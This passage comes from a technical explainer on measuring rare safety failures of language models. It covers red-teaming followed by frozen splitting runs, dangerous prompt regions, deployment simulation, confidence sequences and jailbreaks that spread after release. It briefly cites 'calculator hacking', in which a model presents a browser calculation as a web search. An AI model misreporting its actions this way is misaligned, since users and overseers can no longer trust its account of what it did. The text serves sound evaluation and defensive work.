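$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t \mid \text{conversation so far})}{q(x_t \mid \text{conversation so far})},$$

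where $x_t$ is the target's answer in turn $t$, $p$ is the original model and $q$ the unsafe one. The attacker can therefore be a program whose probabilities nobody can compute, as long as it reacts to the text alone and not to which model wrote it. With a simulated attacker in the role of the user, the result is that attacker's success probability. To estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, the simulated user would have to behave like real users.

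## How can red-teaming and splitting be combined in one evaluation?

Splitting can estimate the probability of failure, which red-teaming can't, but red-teaming can find kinds of failure that splitting misses. An evaluation can use red-teaming first and splitting second. Red-teamers begin by searching however they like. The team then freezes every choice that could affect the probability estimate, makes new, independent splitting runs, and computes the estimate from those runs alone.

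This applies the two-run remedy for adaptive levels on a larger scale, with the red team's search as the pilot run. Once the search ends, everything it produced is part of the history, so the conditional-mean lemma applies to the runs that follow.

### What to freeze

| Choice | What freezing it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | The meaning of the number | The estimate goes out of date as traffic changes |
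| Model and decoding rule | All runs estimate the same probability | After a fix, the second phase has to start again |
| Judge | Nobody can redefine failure to suit the results | Judge errors found later remain in the main estimate |
| Score function | Each run stays unbiased | A better idea has to wait for the next run |
| Levels | Runs that refresh prompts with Markov chain moves stay unbiased | Badly placed levels raise the variance |
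| Number of runs | Nobody can stop at a convenient moment | The final interval may be too wide to be useful |

Developers usually want to fix the weaknesses a red team has found. They should do this before the freeze, so that the second phase measures the model they intend to release.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give a practical example of a freeze in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They predicted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways after release. They fixed the judge's instructions and registered their predictions on 6 March 2026. After improving their method, they registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

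After looking at the results, they found a mistake in their calculations for a rival method. Correcting it raised the p-value for their method's advantage (the chance of seeing an advantage at least that large if neither method were better) from 0.006 to 0.047. They published both sets of results and say that the corrected comparison no longer counts as a confirmatory test. An evaluator who finds an error after the freeze can do the same.

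### Training the score function

Evaluators can train a classifier on red-team transcripts to predict whether a partial answer will end in failure, then use its prediction as the score for splitting. The transcripts aren't a representative sample, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because splitting is unbiased with any fixed score. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal representations can predict the safety of an answer after very few tokens, so a classifier might learn useful signals even from the openings of harmful answers.

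The classifier may give too low a score to kinds of failure that the red team did not find. One way to check is to leave one kind of failure out of the training data and see how the classifier ranks it.

People can also label the transcripts to test the judge and correct its instructions, as long as they finish before the freeze.

### A dangerous region and the rest

Red-teamers can also turn their findings into a rule that defines a dangerous region $R$ of prompts, such as all requests for a recipe inside a story. Software must be able to apply the rule to any prompt without seeing the model's answer. The failure probability then has two parts:

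$$P = P(R)\,P(\text{failure} \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(\text{failure} \mid \text{not } R).$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in $R$ and the model fails on 2% of those. The region then contributes $10^{-4} \times 0.02 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $P$. The team also tests a million random prompts from outside $R$ and sees no failures, so the 95% upper bound on the contribution from outside $R$ is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. If the region's contribution were known exactly, $P$ would be between $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

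In practice, the region's contribution also has to be estimated. An operator could apply the rule to 50 million logged messages, which takes no calls to the model under test, and then send the model only the roughly 5,000 that fall in $R$. The model would fail on about 100 of them. Dividing 100 by 50 million gives an estimate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, with a relative error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need 50 million calls to the model for the same accuracy.

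To get a 95% upper bound on $P$, we can add a 97.5% upper bound for the region to a 97.5% upper bound for the rest. Each has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low is no more than the sum of these chances, 5% (the union bound). Adding two 95% bounds would guarantee only 90% confidence. With 100 failures, the region's upper limit is about $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$. The limit for the rest is $\ln 40 / 10^6$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, so the bound on $P$ is about $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$.

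Williams and colleagues use the same method for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought of yet. They assume there are at most ten such kinds and allow a 0.5% chance of missing each one. With about 700,000 sampled answers, any kind that occurs in at least one answer in 35,000 has a 99.5% chance of appearing ten times or more. The guarantee also assumes that their audit detects every kind that appears that often.

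Most of the bound of $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$ comes from prompts outside $R$, where the team saw no failures at all. Reducing the 95% bound for those prompts to a tenth of the region's contribution would take 15 million failure-free draws. Splitting can give a more precise estimate with less sampling. If ten runs on prompts from outside $R$ average $4 \times 10^{-7}$ with a standard error of $1 \times 10^{-7}$, the total is $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$. The two parts are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the total is

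$$\sqrt{(2 \times 10^{-7})^2 + (1 \times 10^{-7})^2} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-7}.$$

This standard error is trustworthy only if the runs found every important route to failure. The upper bound doesn't depend on that assumption, so both are worth reporting.

The team must also freeze $R$. If one of the million prompts outside $R$ fails, the 95% bound for the rest rises from $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$. If the team then enlarged $R$ to include that prompt and reported no failures outside it, they would hide the evidence that the original $R$ was incomplete.

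Testing safeguards separately can also give a smaller upper bound if they fail independently. Suppose a harmful answer has to get past both the model's training and a filter, and each has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. The upper bound on each failure rate is 0.003, and with independence we can multiply the two to get $9 \times 10^{-6}$. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that without assumptions about how the failures are related, testing the parts gains nothing over testing the whole system. Splitting doesn't need independence because it tests each stage on samples that have passed the previous one.

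### Where the reference distribution comes from

A model that hasn't been released has no traffic, so Williams and colleagues use deployment simulation. They pick a random user message from recent conversations with an earlier model, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next answer. Splitting runs can start from the same truncated conversations.

The estimates are based on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cover only users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and they exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files.

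OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real system. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences. Even then, cutting a splitting estimate's relative error from 20% to 10% would do little to improve a prediction of the failure rate after release.

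Simulation did better than OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which came from conversations in which earlier models had failed. When the rate of a type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The difficult prompts found no extremist content failures in any of the four models tested, although the rate in real traffic ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers. But simulation was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

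It also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one message in 200,000. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as the region calculation does.

### What if the distribution is wrong?

The simplest check is to repeat the estimate with other plausible distributions. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic, so outside evaluators can get a rough answer without private logs. Misbehaviour rates often varied more over time under a single model than from one model to the next, so an evaluator should try several time periods.

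Publishing the size of $R$ and its failure rate separately lets readers adjust the estimate for a different mix of prompts. If prompts in $R$ become ten times as common, the region's contribution rises from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

There are also mathematical limits on how much a small change can matter. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, consider a distribution with an adjustable parameter, which for prompts could be the popularity of a topic. Let $W$ be the derivative of a prompt's log-probability with respect to this parameter, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of $W$. A standard bound says that the relative change in $p$, per unit change in the parameter, is at most $\sigma\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. At $p = 10^{-6}$ this is $1{,}000\,\sigma$, which is too large to be useful. They prove that the relative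 increase is at most

$$\min_{\alpha > 0} \frac{\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\alpha W}] - \log p}{\alpha}.$$

If $W$ has a normal distribution, this equals $\sigma\sqrt{-2\log p}$, or about $5.3\,\sigma$ at $p = 10^{-6}$. With $\sigma = 1$, changing the parameter by 0.01 would raise the failure probability by about 5%. The bound holds for every event of that probability, so it doesn't depend on how the judge defines failure. But it covers only small changes of the kind the parameter describes, and a new jailbreak is unlikely to be one.

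### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the many that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict this from a small sample. They estimate the failure probability of each prompt and study how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. Let $q_n$ be the failure probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

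$$-\log q_n \approx A\,n^{-b}.$$

They fit $A$ and $b$ to the ten highest values in the sample and extrapolate. For example, if one prompt in 100 exceeds $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts $n$ shrinks the exponent by a third. The forecast is about $10^{-2.7}$ (0.002) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.8}$ (0.017) for the worst of 100,000.

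The tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and in most tests a failure meant that the tested model produced one particular harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time.

Forecasting the worst prompt's value is different from estimating the failure probability $P$, because that value depends on how many prompts there are and which ones happen to arrive. Like the extrapolation from a less safe model, the forecast isn't guaranteed to be unbiased.

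Forecasts can still help in the first phase, when a team chooses an automated attacker. With a fixed budget, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted which of two attackers would find the worse prompt in 63% of 223 settings. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, their predictions were right 79% of the time.

### Looking at the results early

Evaluators often want to check results as they arrive and stop when the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this, because its guarantee applies to a single sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks after every draw has many chances to stop when the interval happens to be wrong. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ with a stronger guarantee, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines as

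$$P(p \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 0.95.$$

An evaluator can then stop at any time and for any reason, and the interval is still valid, though the average at that moment may be biased.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain the idea with gamblers. For each possible value $m$ of the failure probability, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at odds that would be fair if $m$ were correct. If $m$ is correct, the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. We can therefore rule out every $m$ whose gambler reaches 20 units.

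The method requires the average of each new observation, given the past, to always be the same $p$. This is also the lemma's condition, so the team can redesign its splitting runs as it goes. The observations must also be bounded, which Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, define as having known lower and upper limits.

Whether the intervals are narrow enough at $10^{-6}$ depends on the bets. A simple confidence sequence in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) has a margin of $\pm 0.0018$ after a million draws. Reducing that to $\pm 10^{-6}$ would take nearly four trillion. (The formula is slightly too narrow to hold at every sample size when the probability is near one half, but this doesn't matter for rare failures.)

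Better bets do far better with direct sampling. Let each gambler stake half their money on the next answer being harmless. A harmless answer then multiplies the money by about $1 + m/2$, and a failure halves it. After $n$ draws with $k$ failures, the upper limit is about

$$\frac{2\,(\ln 20 + k \ln 2)}{n}.$$

Ten failures in ten million draws give an upper limit of $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$. An ordinary one-sided interval gives $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$, so allowing early looks at the results raises the limit only slightly.

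Splitting runs give much weaker upper limits than lower limits. A run's estimate could in principle be as high as 1, and the gambler must be able to pay if that happens. The bets must therefore be so small that, even if every run returned exactly $10^{-6}$, ruling out $2 \times 10^{-6}$ would take about three million runs. Lower limits don't have this problem, because an estimate can't be below zero. Eight runs that each return $10^{-6}$ are enough to rule out every value up to $5 \times 10^{-7}$. A safe upper limit has to come from direct draws or from a proof that no run can return a large estimate.

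Importance weights widen the range further. In the earlier example, where the operator tests one low-risk message in a thousand, an observation can be as high as 1,000. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) deals with this by building one confidence sequence for a cheap approximation and another for its weighted corrections, and adding the two. An evaluator can likewise add confidence sequences for $R$ and for the rest, as long as their chances of error add up to 5%.

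### What a report must state

A failure probability on its own tells a reader very little. The report should also give:

- the exact model version, decoding rule and any filters around the model;
- the source, dates and exclusions of the reference distribution, and how the estimate changes under other distributions;
- the definition of failure, the judge's known errors and whether people checked the flagged answers;
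- the score function, levels, number of particles and number of runs;
- the estimate from every run, including zeros, with an interval and a separate upper bound;
- the size and failure rate of any dangerous region;
- the date of the freeze and every later change, with results from before and after.

An evaluation should list red-team results separately, with the attackers' budget. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions both jailbreak tests and a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a kind of failure never appeared in 54,000 random tasks, the 95% upper bound on its probability would be about $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The jailbreak tests can't lower that bound, because they don't sample ordinary tasks.

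### When attackers adapt after release

Releasing a model changes the prompts it receives, because users discover what it can do and attackers learn which prompts work and share them. In the example above, $P$ was about $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, and it comes to make up one message in 10,000, it adds $9 \times 10^{-5}$ to $P$. The failure probability is then nearly 40 times what it was, although the model hasn't changed.

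The original estimate was correct for the old distribution. More particles or a better score wouldn't have predicted the change, because the change depended on what people did later. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model, which their forecasts don't cover.

Developers can keep searching and measuring after release. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it runs automated red-teaming throughout deployment and reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. Each fix changes the model and each new attack changes the traffic, so the evaluator has to repeat the second phase with recent prompts. Until then, the operator can still use a measured failure rate for a specific attack by multiplying it by that attack's current share of traffic.
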